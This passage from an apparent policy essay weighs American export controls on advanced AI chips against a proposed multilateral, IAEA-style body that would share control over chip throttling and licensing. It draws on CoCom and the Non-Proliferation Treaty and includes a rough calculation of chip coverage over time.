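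Technology controls and treaties have coexisted before. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and during that time the two sides signed several major arms agreements. Resentment of controls is more likely to spoil a treaty that depends on the chips themselves. If China's leading laboratories have moved to Huawei by the time negotiations start, inspectors will learn nothing about them from a function in Nvidia's chips, and Beijing will have to agree to build an equivalent function into China's own.

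### Sharing control

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a multilateral body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Several parties would have to agree before a chip could be slowed, lose its licence or be restricted to approved places, so no government could act alone. This is the multi-party signing described earlier, with states among the key holders.

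The chips would log large training runs and report at intervals. A missed report would limit what a chip could do but wouldn't immediately shut it off. Unusual patterns of use, or a training run above an agreed size, would lead to closer inspection. A country that broke the rules would first have to correct the violation, then lose its certification, and finally be referred to the member states, which could cut off its supply of chips.

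Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would do much of the compliance checking and settle disputes, and small countries would pool their experts. Development banks would pay for early use of the chips in health, farming and education. Civil society groups would have formal seats and access to the audit records. Gomes argues that without such arrangements, poorer countries could use the controls but not govern them.

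The proposal is weakest when rules must be enforced against a powerful member. The IAEA reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto a response. The paper concedes that enforcement is difficult in times of tension and that AI moves faster than diplomacy. The proposal also doesn't solve Vipra's problem of exempt chips unless inspectors can count the chips leaving the factories.

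The nuclear comparison also brings in an old grievance about unequal treatment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested one before 1967 and forbids them to all its other members. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. The treaty is openly unequal, but it has lasted for over half a century. Nearly every state has joined, and only four outside the five have nuclear weapons today.

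Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did get something in return. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members could be fairly sure that their neighbours were not building bombs. The complaint that the five have not kept their promise on disarmament is probably the treaty's biggest legitimacy problem. An equivalent bargain for AI would give countries that accept the controls access to compute, and would also place limits on the leading countries. American export policy has offered access to some buyers, but it has not offered limits on the leading countries.

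Whether a shared control would cover more chips than a purely American one depends on how long it takes to negotiate and how fast substitutes spread. As a rough illustration, suppose an American control covers 90% of the world's advanced AI chips in its first year and loses 10 percentage points a year as substitutes spread. Over ten years, its yearly coverage adds up to 450 points. A shared control with a steady 80% coverage would exceed that total if negotiations took no more than about four years, assuming no coverage in the meantime. If substitutes spread half as fast, the American total would rise to 675, and negotiations would have to finish within about a year and a half for the shared control to do better.

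The United States could also run its own control while negotiating a shared one. This would work better than doing either alone, unless the American control made other governments refuse to sign the shared agreement, and there is little evidence on whether it would. Bargaining may be the harder problem. The United States has the most to offer while its chokepoint is strong, but that is also when it has the least reason to share control. Once Chinese chips are good enough to train leading models, it will have strong reason to share control but much less to offer in return.
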